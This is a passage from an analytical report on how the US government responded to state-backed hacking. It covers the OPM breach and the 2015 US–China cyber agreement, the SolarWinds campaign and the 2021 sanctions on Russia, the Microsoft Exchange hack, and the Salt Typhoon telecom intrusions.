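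The boldest proposal was to breach the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, to show the country's leaders that they could lose control of what their citizens read. In *Retaliating Against China's Great Firewall*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations divided the idea into three kinds of operation: exposing embarrassing information about leaders, helping Chinese users reach blocked foreign sites, and disabling controls inside China. He thought Beijing already believed that Washington was doing the first two. The State Department had spent more than $100 million on anti-censorship technology and on training activists, so China might not recognize more of the same as a reply to the OPM hack. Disabling the controls could lead to serious escalation, because Chinese leaders would see it as a new threat to national security and out of proportion to the theft.

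Segal instead proposed matching the response to the offence, with sanctions for intellectual property theft and counterintelligence operations for spying. A public outcry would have had little effect on counterintelligence, since its officers do most of their work in secret.

Davidson's *Here's What the Chinese Media Is Saying About a U.S. Response* collects articles in which Chinese newspapers attacked even the talk of retaliation. Writers for the state news agency Xinhua pointed out that Washington would not accuse China openly but was "beating the drum of retaliation". Others predicted that a counterattack would speed up the growth of China's own cyber forces. The administration provoked some of the resentment that an open accusation would have caused, without gaining the benefits of making one.

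Officials never announced a response. They may have carried one out in secret, since Sanger had warned that a response might not be obvious.

### The line between spying and commercial theft

The administration had already brought criminal charges over commercial theft. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking Westinghouse, SolarWorld, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and the United Steelworkers union. The charges included economic espionage. Prosecutors alleged that the officers had stolen information that would help the victims' Chinese competitors, some of them state-owned.

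On 16 September 2015, Obama distinguished between government espionage and the theft of companies' trade secrets in a speech to a group of chief executives (White House, *Remarks to the Business Roundtable and a Question-and-Answer Session*, 2015). He said the United States understood that all states, itself included, gathered intelligence, and that it would try to stop China from stealing state secrets but expected China to keep trying. He called stealing companies' trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop".

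The government had drawn the same distinction in 2014, when officials privately traced intrusions into unclassified White House and State Department networks to hackers linked to the Russian government but did not publicly accuse Moscow, because they considered the intrusions ordinary spying. Its restraint over OPM was therefore consistent with how it had acted when far fewer people were paying attention, which suggests that the summer's publicity had little effect on its decision.

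Under this distinction, as the Post's reporters pointed out, Washington seemed willing to go further to protect the secrets of steel companies than to protect its own employees. A government could also tolerate espionage and still penalize it. Robert Knake, a former White House cyber official, noted that both sides arrested and expelled spies during the Cold War, and that these penalties had been an important deterrent. Hackers working from China or Russia did not face that risk, so a state could steal far more than it could with human agents, and with fewer consequences.

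Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, later concluded that the United States felt constrained in responding to Russia and China because it did not want to limit its own freedom to spy. Obama hinted at the extent of that freedom when he told the executives that America was "still the best at this".

### The sanctions threat and the September accord

At the end of August, anonymous officials told the Washington Post that the administration was drawing up sanctions over Chinese hacking and could decide on them within two weeks. Fortune (2015) reported that they would have been the first use of the sanctions programme for hackers that Obama had created in April. The sanctions would have targeted Chinese companies and people who had profited from stolen American trade secrets, but not the OPM hackers.

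Xi's state visit was less than a month away. He sent an envoy, Meng Jianzhu, who spent four days in talks on hacking before Obama spoke to the executives, according to Brookings' *Will the United States impose cyber sanctions on China?*. Obama told the executives that the United States was preparing measures to get China's attention. Fortune (2015) reported the same day that the administration had apparently decided to wait until after the visit.

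The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) sets out the agreement the two presidents announced on 25 September. Its central promise was that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, to give companies or commercial sectors a competitive advantage. Each side also promised to help the other investigate cybercrime coming from its own territory. They agreed to hold ministerial talks twice a year, set up a hotline and form a group of senior experts to discuss rules for state behavior online.

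The agreement did not bar the two governments from spying on each other, so China could have repeated the OPM theft without breaking it. The Diplomat (2018) pointed out that Washington wanted this omission so that its own agencies would remain free to spy. The wording also left another gap, because a state that stole aircraft designs could say it wanted them for its air force, and an outsider would have trouble proving that it had meant to help a company.

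At Obama and Xi's joint news conference, the only question about hacking concerned theft from American businesses. Obama called the agreement progress but asked, "are words followed by actions?" He said he could still use sanctions against hackers for past as well as future actions, according to the White House's *The President’s News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015). Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. Obama replied that he could not guarantee the actions of every American either, but he wanted an assurance that the Chinese government was not sponsoring the theft.

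The companies that stood to gain most had said little publicly. Obama complained to the executives that firms with problems in China asked for his help but wanted their names left out because they feared Chinese punishment. He said this usually made it impossible to confront Beijing with facts. The OPM breach had made the front pages and affected tens of millions of people, while many victims of commercial theft preferred to stay anonymous. Yet the threatened sanctions and the agreement dealt with commercial theft. Anger over OPM may have made the threat more believable in Beijing, but it did not determine what Washington asked for.

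### Whether Chinese commercial hacking fell

FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (June 2016) covers 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China. The groups were active in 60 to 70 networks a month in 2014 and, according to an analysis on Lawfare, in fewer than ten a month from the autumn of 2015. In Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), Reuters reported a fall of 90 percent over two years and said that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

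The timing is a problem for that interpretation, because the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, warned readers not to take the figures as proof that the deal was working. FireEye's analysts gave several possible causes: Xi was reorganizing the military and bringing its hackers under central control, researchers had exposed Chinese groups in detail in 2013, and the Justice Department had indicted the five officers just before the decline began. John Carlin, who had led the department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the indictment when MIT Technology Review asked about the decline.

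FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so some of the drop may be due to hackers getting better at hiding. After the agreement, the company still saw Chinese groups inside semiconductor firms, at least two American high-tech companies and a healthcare company.

Two years later the evidence was still ambiguous. A 2018 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, found few intrusions that blatantly broke the agreement, but argued that its vague terms made violations hard to prove and that more skilled hackers were still targeting the industries Beijing cared about most. Another of the agreement's promises was tested more clearly when American officials asked China to help stop employees of Boyusec, a Chinese security firm, from hacking companies. The officials kept their indictment sealed while they waited, then made the charges public after receiving "no meaningful response",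 according to Adam Hickey, a senior Justice Department lawyer.

The agreement was more successful as a statement of principle. The other G20 members soon accepted the rule against commercial hacking, and *The Obama-Xi Summit and the Prospects for a Global Norm* (Burke, 2021) credits the summit with laying the foundation for an international norm.

### Congress turns on the agency

Members of Congress could put pressure on OPM more easily than on Beijing. House and Senate committees questioned the agency's director, Katherine Archuleta, in a series of hearings in June 2015, and several members called for her to leave office. She resigned on 10 July, the day after the agency announced that the background files of 21.5 million people had been stolen.

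The House oversight committee investigated the breach for a year, and in September 2016 its Republican majority published the 241-page report *The OPM Data Breach*. The investigators blamed OPM's leaders for ignoring years of warnings from the agency's inspector general about basic security. They called the breach a failure "of culture and leadership, not technology", in a passage quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*.

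The investigators also accused the agency of misleading Congress to play down the damage. OPM had first said the 2014 and 2015 intrusions were unconnected, but the investigators found that they were linked. FedSmith (2016) reported that the investigators accused Donna Seymour, the agency's former chief information officer, of making false statements to Congress.

In the Sony hack, the victim was a private company and the attack looked like an assault on free speech, so politicians of both parties could side with Sony against North Korea. OPM was part of the administration, so Republicans could criticise Obama by attacking the agency's security, without first agreeing on a policy towards China. Jeffrey Carr, who ran a security company, argued in The Christian Science Monitor's *Retaliation against China is the wrong reaction to OPM hack* that the president should stop shifting attention to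 China, fire the people who had made the breach possible and apologise to its victims.

### Weakness or restraint

Goldsmith, a former senior Justice Department lawyer under President George W. Bush, attacked the administration's response as mild and dithering within ten days of the first disclosure, but he thought he understood it. In *Why The Weak And Hesitant Response to the OPM Breach?*, Goldsmith (2015) wrote that the United States could hardly "go ballistic" about something it was trying to do itself. He added that it had more to lose than to gain from harsh sanctions, because China could retaliate or publicly accuse Washington of hypocrisy.

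He then predicted that, because a government could not be seen to do nothing after such a breach, it would impose sanctions that were purely nominal and "designed, at most, for domestic consumption". On this view, publicity forces presidents to act, but only for show. The prediction was wrong about OPM, since the administration did not impose even nominal sanctions, though officials talked about them a good deal.

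By September Goldsmith was harsher, calling the administration's position embarrassing. It had leaked threats of sanctions and then put them off, as he said it had done for years. Obama had said that hacking could reach a point where it became a core national security threat. Goldsmith listed more than a dozen intrusions that investigators or officials had linked to China since 2009 and asked what more Beijing had to do to reach that point. He expected the thefts to continue until the losses were bad enough to justify the harm that fighting back would bring.

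In *Restraint is the best weapon against Chinese hacks*, published in The Christian Science Monitor, Jason Healey of Columbia University argued for restraint. He pointed out that Edward Snowden's leaks had shown heavy American spying on China, so Beijing saw its own hacking as fair return. He also argued that states rarely backed down after a cyberattack and usually built up their own capabilities and struck back. Healey wanted Obama to use Xi's visit to offer limits on American hacking, such as staying out of power grids and nuclear plants, in exchange for Chinese limits. He compared this to the unwritten Cold War understanding that Soviet and American intelligence services would not kill each other's officers. If China refused, the rest of the world would at least see that Washington had tried the peaceful option first.

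Goldsmith and Healey both thought that harsh retaliation would hurt the United States, but Goldsmith thought holding back would encourage more theft, while Healey thought it would prevent escalation.

The September agreement partly supports each of them. Healey had written that China would respond in kind to threats, but a threat of sanctions came just before a Chinese concession. However, that concession was a promise Washington could honestly make in return. The United States did not intend to stop spying on governments, so it had nothing comparable to trade for the safety of its own personnel files. Threatening China over OPM would have meant demanding that Beijing accept a rule Washington would not keep.

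The United States also had interests in its relationship with China beyond hacking. At the news conference with Xi, Obama welcomed China's plan for a carbon market two months before the Paris climate conference, and he said that China had been critical to the talks that produced the nuclear deal with Iran. Segal thought Chinese leaders had probably calculated that Washington would not sacrifice their cooperation on global problems over hacking. As with Iran and the Las Vegas Sands hack, diplomacy is a serious alternative to the rules of spying as an explanation for the lack of open punishment.

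### Arrests and late accusations

Chinese authorities reportedly arrested a group of hackers in September 2015 in connection with the breach, according to The Daily Dot. In December, during the first ministerial talks under the agreement in Washington, Xinhua described the OPM hack as a criminal case rather than a state operation. Fortune (2015) noted that Xinhua gave no motive for the theft and did not say whether American officials agreed. The arrests allowed China to cooperate without admitting anything. If the hackers were working for the state, as American officials believed, the arrests were either staged or used to give up people the government could spare.

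In August 2017 the FBI arrested Yu Pingan, a Chinese national from Shanghai, when he landed in Los Angeles. Prosecutors accused him of conspiring to supply hackers with malware, including a rare program called Sakula. Investigators had linked Sakula to thefts at OPM and the health insurer Anthem, but the complaint concerned attacks on American companies and did not mention OPM.

Official blame came late and almost in passing. Donald Trump, then president-elect, told the *New York Times* in January 2017 that China had "hacked 20 million government names", according to Fortune's *Trump Denounces Russian Hacking Controversy as a 'Political Witch Hunt'* (2017). He was complaining about the attention given to Russia's hacking of the Democratic Party and asked why nobody talked about OPM. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump on hacking of the Democratic National Committee* reported that days later he said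 only that it was "probably China".

When asked on 20 September 2018 whether a new cyber strategy would threaten Americans' privacy, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, replied that foreign hackers were the real threat and cited "the hacking of the Office of Personnel Management by China". He said his own file was probably among those that had "found a new residence in Beijing", according to the White House's *Press Briefing on the National Cyber Strategy* (2018). The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, described this as the first time a senior official had directly linked Beijing to the theft. Bolton announced no penalty for the breach, which had happened more than three years earlier.

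William Barr, the attorney general, repeated the accusation on 10 February 2020, though some accounts treat his statement as the first. He was announcing charges against four Chinese military officers for hacking the credit-reporting company Equifax and stealing the personal details of nearly 150 million Americans. In the speech, published as *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, he listed earlier Chinese thefts of personal data from OPM, Anthem and the Marriott hotel chain.

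Barr said the United States did not normally prosecute foreign soldiers and spies for doing their jobs abroad. He made an exception for the "deliberate, indiscriminate theft of vast amounts of sensitive personal data" belonging to civilians, and said American agencies did not do this. By that standard, a theft could be too large to count as ordinary spying, as the anonymous intelligence official had argued about OPM in 2015. The Equifax indictment also alleged theft of the company's trade secrets, which made it an easier case under the old distinction. Barr announced no charges over the OPM files.

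## The SolarWinds campaign of 2020–21 and the sanctions on Russia

The Obama administration never openly punished China for taking the OPM files, partly because it regarded the theft as spying. But in April 2021 President Biden sanctioned Russia in part for another spying operation, in which its foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hacked nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The campaign is named after SolarWinds, a Texas software company whose product the hackers had tampered with. A private security company exposed it in December 2020, six weeks before Biden succeeded Trump, so both administrations had to deal with it.

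### The tampered update

SolarWinds makes software that large organizations use to monitor their computer networks. Its Orion program runs on a customer's own machines and connects to much of the rest of the network. SolarWinds sends customers regular updates to Orion and signs each one digitally so that they can confirm where it came from. Few customers check anything beyond the signature. A spy who could slip code into an update before SolarWinds signed it would therefore reach thousands of networks when customers installed it.

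The SVR took more than a year to get malicious code into Orion. The hackers had been inside SolarWinds' systems for at least nine months when they first tested, in October 2019, whether they could add code to Orion unnoticed, according to the company's *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*. Investigators could not establish how they had first got in. In February 2020 the hackers planted a program that inserted a malicious file as engineers assembled a new version of Orion, as the law professor Robert Chesney explains in *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign* (2021). The stored source code looked normal because the hackers never altered it. SolarWinds signed the tampered versions and released them between March and June 2020.

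On a customer's machine, the hidden code did nothing for about two weeks. It then looked for security programs and shut itself down if it found any that it could not disable. Otherwise it contacted a server controlled by the SVR, disguising its messages as Orion's routine reports to SolarWinds. The hackers used the first message to identify the victim. If the victim did not interest them, they usually removed the code, which made discovery less likely.

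In the networks they wanted to exploit, the hackers installed more tools and looked for a way into the emails and documents that the victim kept on Microsoft's online services. One method was to steal the secret key that the victim's login server used to confirm employees' identities, which let the hackers log in as any employee.

### How many victims the hackers entered

About 18,000 customers downloaded a tampered update, and many news reports treated them all as victims. SolarWinds later estimated that the hackers had used the update to break into fewer than 100. Some customers had never installed it, others had installed it on servers without internet access, where it could not contact the SVR, and the hackers pursued only a few of the rest.

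The company had an interest in reporting a low figure, but the government's count was similar. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, said on 17 February 2021 that the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki* (2021). Her total may include victims that never ran the tampered software. Chesney notes that in January the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was investigating cases in which the hackers might have guessed passwords instead.

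Officials used larger numbers when justifying punishing Russia. In April the White House referred to more than 16,000 computer systems that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted. The Treasury wrote that the intrusion had "compromised thousands of U.S. government and private sector networks", which is true only if receiving the hidden code counts as a compromise.

The smaller group of real victims still included valuable targets. Senator Ron Wyden said after a briefing that the hackers had broken into dozens of Treasury Department email accounts and into systems used by its most senior officials. Microsoft found that the hackers had viewed some of its source code. Neuberger said they probably had access to any file or email on a network they entered.

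### How FireEye made the campaign public

One of the victims was FireEye, whose investigators had worked on the Sony hack. On 8 December 2020 its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, announced that hackers who seemed to work for a government had stolen the tools his company used to test its clients' defences. On 13 December he disclosed that the same hackers had been breaking into organizations around the world through a tampered software update. That day Reuters reported the breaches of federal agencies and linked them to Cozy Bear, a nickname for hackers who work for the SVR (EuRepoC 2024).

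The government did not choose when the campaign became public, and its agencies seem to have missed the hackers until FireEye found them. Neuberger later said the hackers had launched their intrusions from computers inside the United States, where intelligence agencies can see little of what happens on private networks. Officials could no longer watch the hackers quietly or say nothing, as some might have preferred. The public also had a suspect from the first day, four months before the government formally named one.

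### Demands during a change of president

Senators called for retaliation within the week. Dick Durbin, the second-ranking Democrat in the Senate, told CNN on 16 December that the hack was "virtually a declaration of war". The next day he said that he did not want an invasion but that the United States should "respond in kind", according to Air Force Times' *No. 2 Senate Democrat* (2020). Senator Marco Rubio, a Republican, wanted retaliation that went beyond sanctions. Pollsters also asked the public about retaliation, but the senators were the first to demand it publicly.

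Most lawyers thought the talk of war was wrong. Several told Reuters that an act of war requires violence or destruction and that stealing information is espionage (*Suspected Russian Hack of U.S. Government*, reprinted in Insurance Journal, 2020). If a hack is not a use of force, the Pentagon's law of war manual allows only responses short of force, such as protests and embargoes. John Bellinger, formerly the State Department's top lawyer, was less certain because nobody yet knew whether the hackers had disrupted anything. The lawyer Yevgeny Vindman argued in *Is the SolarWinds Cyberattack an Act of War?* (2021) that the law on cyberattacks was so unsettled that the United States could largely decide for itself whether the hack was an act of war.

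President Trump resisted blaming Russia. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, said on 18 December that the Russians were clearly responsible. White House officials had prepared a statement calling Russia the "main actor" but were told at the last minute to stand down (Tucker and Bajak, *Hack of federal agencies 'likely Russian in origin,' say security agencies*, 2021). On 19 December Trump tweeted that the media were exaggerating the hack and that China might have done it. The tweet tagged Pompeo, according to Fortune's *Faced with massive suspected Russian cyber-attack on the U.S. government* (2020).

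On 5 January 2021, the security agencies and the FBI contradicted Trump in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), which described the hackers as "likely Russian in origin" and the campaign as an intelligence-gathering effort. Members of Congress who had already heard this in private briefings had been pressing the White House to publish it. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, complained that a tentative attribution had taken more than three weeks. Trump left office two weeks later without penalizing Russia for the hack.

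Biden, then president-elect, had already committed himself to a response. On 17 December he promised to impose "substantial costs" on those responsible for such attacks, according to Axios' *Biden promises retaliation for cyberattack on government agencies* (2020). He told the television host Stephen Colbert that people and organizations would face financial repercussions. Ron Klain, his incoming chief of staff, went further on 20 December, promising both sanctions and steps to weaken the hackers' ability to attack again, as DW's *Biden's team vows sanctions over hack attacks* (2020) reported. In a speech on 22 December, archived by The American Presidency Project, Biden criticized Trump for playing down the hack and said that it could not go unanswered. He also said that he would "probably respond in kind", according to SecurityWeek.

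Both presidents faced the same disclosure and many of the same demands, so publicity cannot explain why they responded so differently. Trump had resisted blaming Moscow for hacking throughout his term. Biden could use the issue against Trump, and he risked less by making promises before he took office. Trump also had less time, since the investigation was still in its early stages when he left. But he could have blamed Russia with little risk, and his own officials were ready to do so.

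Biden's promises may have limited his choices later. After he took office, aides reportedly warned him that the hack looked like intelligence gathering, which restricted his options for a direct response, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. But he had already said publicly that Russia would face consequences, and when he announced the penalties in April, he presented them as fulfilling what he had said during the campaign and the transition.

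### The response of 15 April 2021

On his second day in office, Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to review SolarWinds, interference in the 2020 election, the poisoning and jailing of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and reports that Russia had offered the Taliban bounties for attacks on American troops. Axios' *U.S. imposes sweeping sanctions targeting Russian economy* describes the review as covering Russia's "reckless and adversarial actions". The administration sanctioned Russian officials over Navalny on 2 March.

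The Biden administration took longer to respond to SolarWinds. Neuberger said in February that officials were considering Russia's hacking as a whole, including attacks on allies. They were also making sure the hackers had gone. Officials said in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2021) that by 12 March most of the nine hacked agencies had finished independent reviews of their clean-up, and the others had until the end of the month.

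On 15 April, anonymous officials explained the penalties to reporters in a White House briefing. They announced measures over several disputes with Russia at once, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021) lists them under separate headings.

| Measure | What officials said it was for |
|---|---|
| Naming the SVR as the perpetrator, with "high confidence" | SolarWinds |
| Sanctions on six technology companies | Hacking by Russia's intelligence services, including SolarWinds |
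| Ban on American banks buying newly issued Russian government bonds | Russian actions against American sovereignty |
| Expulsion of ten Russian officials | SolarWinds and election interference |
| Sanctions on 32 people and organizations | Election interference and other disinformation |
| Sanctions on eight people and organizations, with allies | The occupation of Crimea |
| Messages through diplomatic, military and intelligence channels | The reported bounties |
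| Measures that would "remain unseen" | Officials did not say |

The accusation itself was the only public measure purely about SolarWinds. Among the penalties, the sanctions on six technology companies were the most closely connected to the hack, but the link was loose. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Russia with Sweeping New Sanctions Authority* (2021) identifies four of the companies as having supported the SVR's hacking, mostly through research and development. It ties the other two, ERA Technopolis and Positive Technologies, only to Russia's military intelligence and domestic security services. The Treasury did not accuse any of the six of taking part in the SolarWinds operation, and it did not add the SVR to the sanctions list. It penalized the companies for working in Russia's technology sector, much as it had sanctioned North Koreans after the Sony hack for the jobs they held.

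The bond ban probably mattered more to Moscow. American banks already could not buy Russian bonds issued in foreign currencies, but the rules did not cover borrowing in roubles, which made up more than 80 percent of Russia's total. Officials said the rouble bond market was worth about $185 billion and foreigners owned about a quarter of it. The officials expected other investors to follow the Americans out of the market and push up Russia's borrowing costs. But the ban covered only bonds bought directly from the Russian government after 14 June. Americans could keep the bonds they had and buy more from other investors.

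Officials gave more than one reason even for the expulsions. They said the expulsions were a response to SolarWinds and the election, but when a reporter asked how they had picked the ten Russians, one official replied that the ten had been acting in a manner inconsistent with their diplomatic status, the usual phrase for spying. Some news reports confused the causes further. Ben Gittleson's *Biden says he warned Putin he could have gone further* (2021) listed the alleged Taliban bounties among the reasons for the sanctions, though officials had said the bounties were not a reason. Officials had only "low to moderate confidence" that Russia had encouraged the attacks.

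Without SolarWinds, Biden would almost certainly still have penalized Russia. He had promised during the campaign, before the hack was discovered, to respond to election interference, and American intelligence concluded in March 2021 that Putin had authorized operations to damage his candidacy. The 32 election-related sanctions would have been an adequate response to that interference. The hack may have led the government to sanction the technology companies as well, and made the bond ban and the expulsions easier to justify. But because the government announced the penalties together, it is impossible to tell how far it would have gone over the hack alone.

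Combining the sanctions for SolarWinds with those for other Russian actions also helped the administration politically. It could look tough without setting a specific penalty for espionage, which other governments could have applied to American spies.

### Executive Order 14024

The White House's *Executive Order 14024* (2021) was the legal basis for the technology sanctions and the bond ban. It lets the government freeze the American assets of anyone who carries out "malicious cyber-enabled activities" for Russia. Unlike Obama's 2015 order on hackers, it does not require a significant threat or a commercial motive, so it clearly covers spying. The Treasury also used the 2015 order against three of the six technology companies, but only for helping Russia's military intelligence and domestic security services.

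Besides hackers, the order allows sanctions on Russian officials and on companies in the technology and defence sectors or any other sector the Treasury chooses. The spouses and adult children of people sanctioned for hacking or as government leaders can also lose access to their assets. The administration used only a small part of this power on the day of signing. An official said the administration would prefer not to use the rest, but that the scope of the order should warn Russia against further hacking or election interference.

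After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Executive Order 14024 became one of the main legal tools for sanctioning Russian banks and companies. Trump renewed the national emergency behind it in March 2026, according to the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Specified Harmful Foreign Activities* (2026). The order stayed in force after concern over SolarWinds faded, and its later uses had little to do with hacking.

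### Proportionality and Russia's reply

Biden called Putin on 13 April to warn him that penalties were coming and to propose a summit. Two days later, in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Russia* (2021), he told reporters that "we could have gone further, but I chose not to do so". He said he wanted to avoid a cycle of escalation and that the two governments could work together on arms control, Iran, North Korea and climate change. When a reporter asked why he had not stopped Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline from Russia to Germany, Biden said he opposed it but that it was a complicated issue for America's allies.

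This was milder than what Biden and Klain had suggested in December. Biden had talked of responding in kind, and Klain of damaging the hackers' capabilities, but neither kind of retaliation appeared in public. The unseen measures may have included it, but outsiders cannot tell, as with North Korea's internet outage in 2014. Diplomacy seems to have limited how severely Biden was willing to punish Russia, whereas it may have stopped Obama from punishing Iran or China at all.

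Russia's response was about as limited. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the principle of reciprocity would apply. The next day Russia announced the expulsion of ten American diplomats. It also sanctioned eight current and former American officials and restricted American-backed non-governmental organizations, according to *US Imposes New Sanctions on Russia* on the legal site JD Supra. Biden and Putin met in Geneva on 16 June.

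Senator Ben Cardin, a Democrat who chaired the Helsinki Commission, applauded the president for "bold action". The commission's *Cardin and Wicker on April 15 Sanctions Against Russia* (2021) shows that he praised the response to hacking, election interference, Crimea and human rights abuses together. Another advantage of bundling these responses was that supporters did not have to agree on which part was deserved.

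### Whether Washington had punished ordinary spying

On the 15 April call, a reporter asked why the SolarWinds hack deserved penalties when the United States and its allies also spied by hacking. An official gave three reasons. The scale of the compromise threatened national security and public safety. Hackers could move from spying to disruption "at the blink of an eye", and Russia had a reckless record. The victims, mostly private organisations, had to pay unusually high clean-up costs. The Treasury also cited the danger to the software supply chain and the theft of FireEye's tools, which other attackers could use if the SVR released them.

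These reasons persuaded some people more than others. Representative Jim Langevin, a Democrat who specialized in cybersecurity, said the hack had "all the trappings of traditional espionage" and asked the administration to explain its new policy fully. Kristen Eichensehr, in Just Security, welcomed the point about disruption because she had argued for it in December, but she noted that the official had not made clear whether the danger came from this operation or from Russian hacking in general. Chesney thought agencies might not agree on which line the Russians had crossed. Canada supported the accusation and gave another reason, that the hack might make people afraid to install software updates.

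The argument about private victims is the most useful to Washington, because it can make that argument without condemning its own spying on foreign governments. The SVR could have spied on the Treasury without giving thousands of unrelated companies a reason to search their networks. By that standard, the OPM breach, in which the hackers took files directly from the agency, was ordinary espionage, although it exposed far more people.

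The argument about disruption is too broad, because it would apply to most spying through computers, including America's. Russia's record makes it more persuasive, since the United States blamed Russian military intelligence for NotPetya, a destructive program that paralysed the shipping company Maersk and many other businesses in 2017. That record is a reason to fear the Russian government, but it is weak evidence of what the SVR was doing in this case. The agencies themselves found in January that the hackers were gathering intelligence.

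Eichensehr thought the hack was probably legal under international law. The penalties were legal either way, because a state can expel diplomats or stop its own banks from buying foreign bonds even if the other state has not violated international law.

### The Microsoft Exchange hack

The best test of the official reasons came almost at once, on 2 March 2021, when Microsoft announced that hackers backed by China were exploiting previously unknown flaws in Exchange Server. Many organizations run this email software on their own machines. *Cybersecurity* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office, the auditor for Congress, explains that the hackers could use the flaws to install programs that gave them remote control and kept working after the victim had repaired the flaws.

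On 19 July the White House said with a high degree of confidence that hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security were responsible for the Exchange hack. Britain, the European Union, NATO and other allies issued statements the same day, though some were more cautious. The EU, for example, said that the hacking had come from Chinese territory. The Justice Department announced charges against four Chinese nationals, but for an earlier hacking campaign. The administration imposed no sanctions over the Exchange hack.

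By the reasoning officials had given in April, the Exchange hack should have drawn at least as severe a response. The White House said the hackers had compromised tens of thousands of computers and networks and left mostly private victims with significant costs. The SVR had chosen about 100 targets out of 18,000 and often removed its code from the rest. The Exchange hackers broke in far more indiscriminately, and criminals soon used the same flaws to spread ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

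Publicity does not explain the difference well either. Companies disclosed both hacks, the press covered both heavily, and Microsoft blamed China for the Exchange hack on the first day. SolarWinds did begin more dramatically, with breaches at the Treasury and other departments and a president disputing who was responsible. Biden had also repeatedly promised in public to punish the SolarWinds hackers, but had made no such promise over Exchange.

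China's economic importance is another likely reason. American companies trade far more with China than with Russia, and Beijing could have retaliated against them, as officials had feared after the OPM breach. Biden also had several other grievances against Russia to punish at the same time, including one that concerned his own election. Officials also held Moscow's record of destructive attacks against it, and China had no comparable record in 2021.

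Washington may also have wanted the joint statement more than sanctions. It was the first time NATO had criticized China's hacking, and some European governments would have been reluctant to join an announcement that included economic penalties. Biden gave reporters a different explanation that day, saying that the investigation was not finished and that he understood the Chinese government to be protecting the hackers rather than doing the hacking itself. That was hard to reconcile with his administration's confidence in its accusation. The United States could also have sanctioned Chinese companies without tying them to the hack, as it had just done with Russian ones.

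### What Russian intelligence did next

On 27 May 2021, six weeks after the sanctions, Microsoft reported that the SVR hackers behind the SolarWinds campaign had taken over an email-marketing account belonging to the US Agency for International Development. They used it to send malicious messages to about 3,000 email accounts in more than 150 organizations, many of them working on aid and human rights. The Justice Department seized two internet domains the hackers had used. The Geneva summit went ahead, and the administration announced no new package of sanctions over the emails.

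In October Microsoft said that the same group had been trying to get into companies that resell and manage online services for other businesses. Microsoft had warned more than 140 of them since May and believed that the hackers had broken into as many as 14. As with SolarWinds, a hacker inside one supplier could reach many of its customers.

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the group had read the emails of some of its senior executives and security staff after guessing the password to an old test account. CISA later ordered federal agencies to check whether the hackers had also obtained the agencies' emails with Microsoft. By then the United States had imposed far harsher sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, so further sanctions over hacking would have added little.

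Nothing in the SVR's later operations suggests that the April sanctions changed its methods, though it might have been more active without them. Biden had warned Russia about further election interference and reckless hacking, but he had not asked it to stop spying. An intelligence service could reasonably conclude that it should keep spying and expect an occasional expulsion or sanction.

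## Salt Typhoon: Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks, 2024–26

Salt Typhoon is analysts' name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into American telephone and internet companies and spied on politicians' phones. The press exposed the campaign in the autumn of 2024, and the U.S. government blamed China within weeks. As with SolarWinds, the presidency changed hands during the case, but this time the outgoing administration imposed the sanctions, which targeted a single company. The Trump administration reportedly planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security (MSS), its main civilian spy agency, then shelved the plan to protect a trade truce.

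### What the hackers could see

Telephone companies record the date, time and recipient of each call and text. Fortune (2024) reported that the hackers sought these records for a large number of customers. The FBI and CISA said on 13 November 2024 that the hackers had accessed the private communications of far fewer people, most of them in government or politics.

Federal authorities had confirmed in October that the hackers targeted the phones of Donald Trump and JD Vance, then candidates for president and vice president, and of people associated with their opponent, Kamala Harris, according to Madhani (2024), in *White House says at least 8 U.S. telecom firms*. Anne Neuberger, Biden's cyber adviser, said the hackers also wanted to identify the owners of many phones around Washington and then choose some for closer spying. She did not believe they had obtained classified communications.

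The hackers also reached information that the companies held because of court-ordered wiretaps, which require them to give investigators a target's communications. A senior intelligence official told the Washington Post that access to the wiretap systems could show Beijing whom the United States was watching. China could then hide its spies' activities or feed American investigators false information.

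The hackers exploited unpatched flaws in Fortinet security devices and took over large Cisco routers, according to KSL's *Chinese hack of US telecoms compromised more firms than previously known*. At one company they obtained the login for an administrator account that controlled more than 100,000 routers. They erased many of their traces, and Neuberger warned that investigators might never learn the full extent of the hack.

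T-Mobile found the intruders early. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable to a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, according to SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026). Other companies had more trouble, and on 4 December 2024 Neuberger said that none of the affected companies had fully removed the hackers.

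### The growing number of victims

Neuberger said that day that at least eight American telecommunications firms had been affected, and another official said a couple of dozen countries had been. By the end of the month she had added a ninth firm, which discovered the hackers after the government sent companies a guide to their methods. She said the hackers had directly affected fewer than 100 people, CyberScoop reported.

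The next official count was much higher. On 27 August 2025 Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said the group had hacked at least 200 American companies, as well as companies in 80 countries (Whittaker, 2025). The FBI also said the hackers had obtained more than a million call records and targeted the calls and texts of more than 100 Americans (Fortune, 2025).

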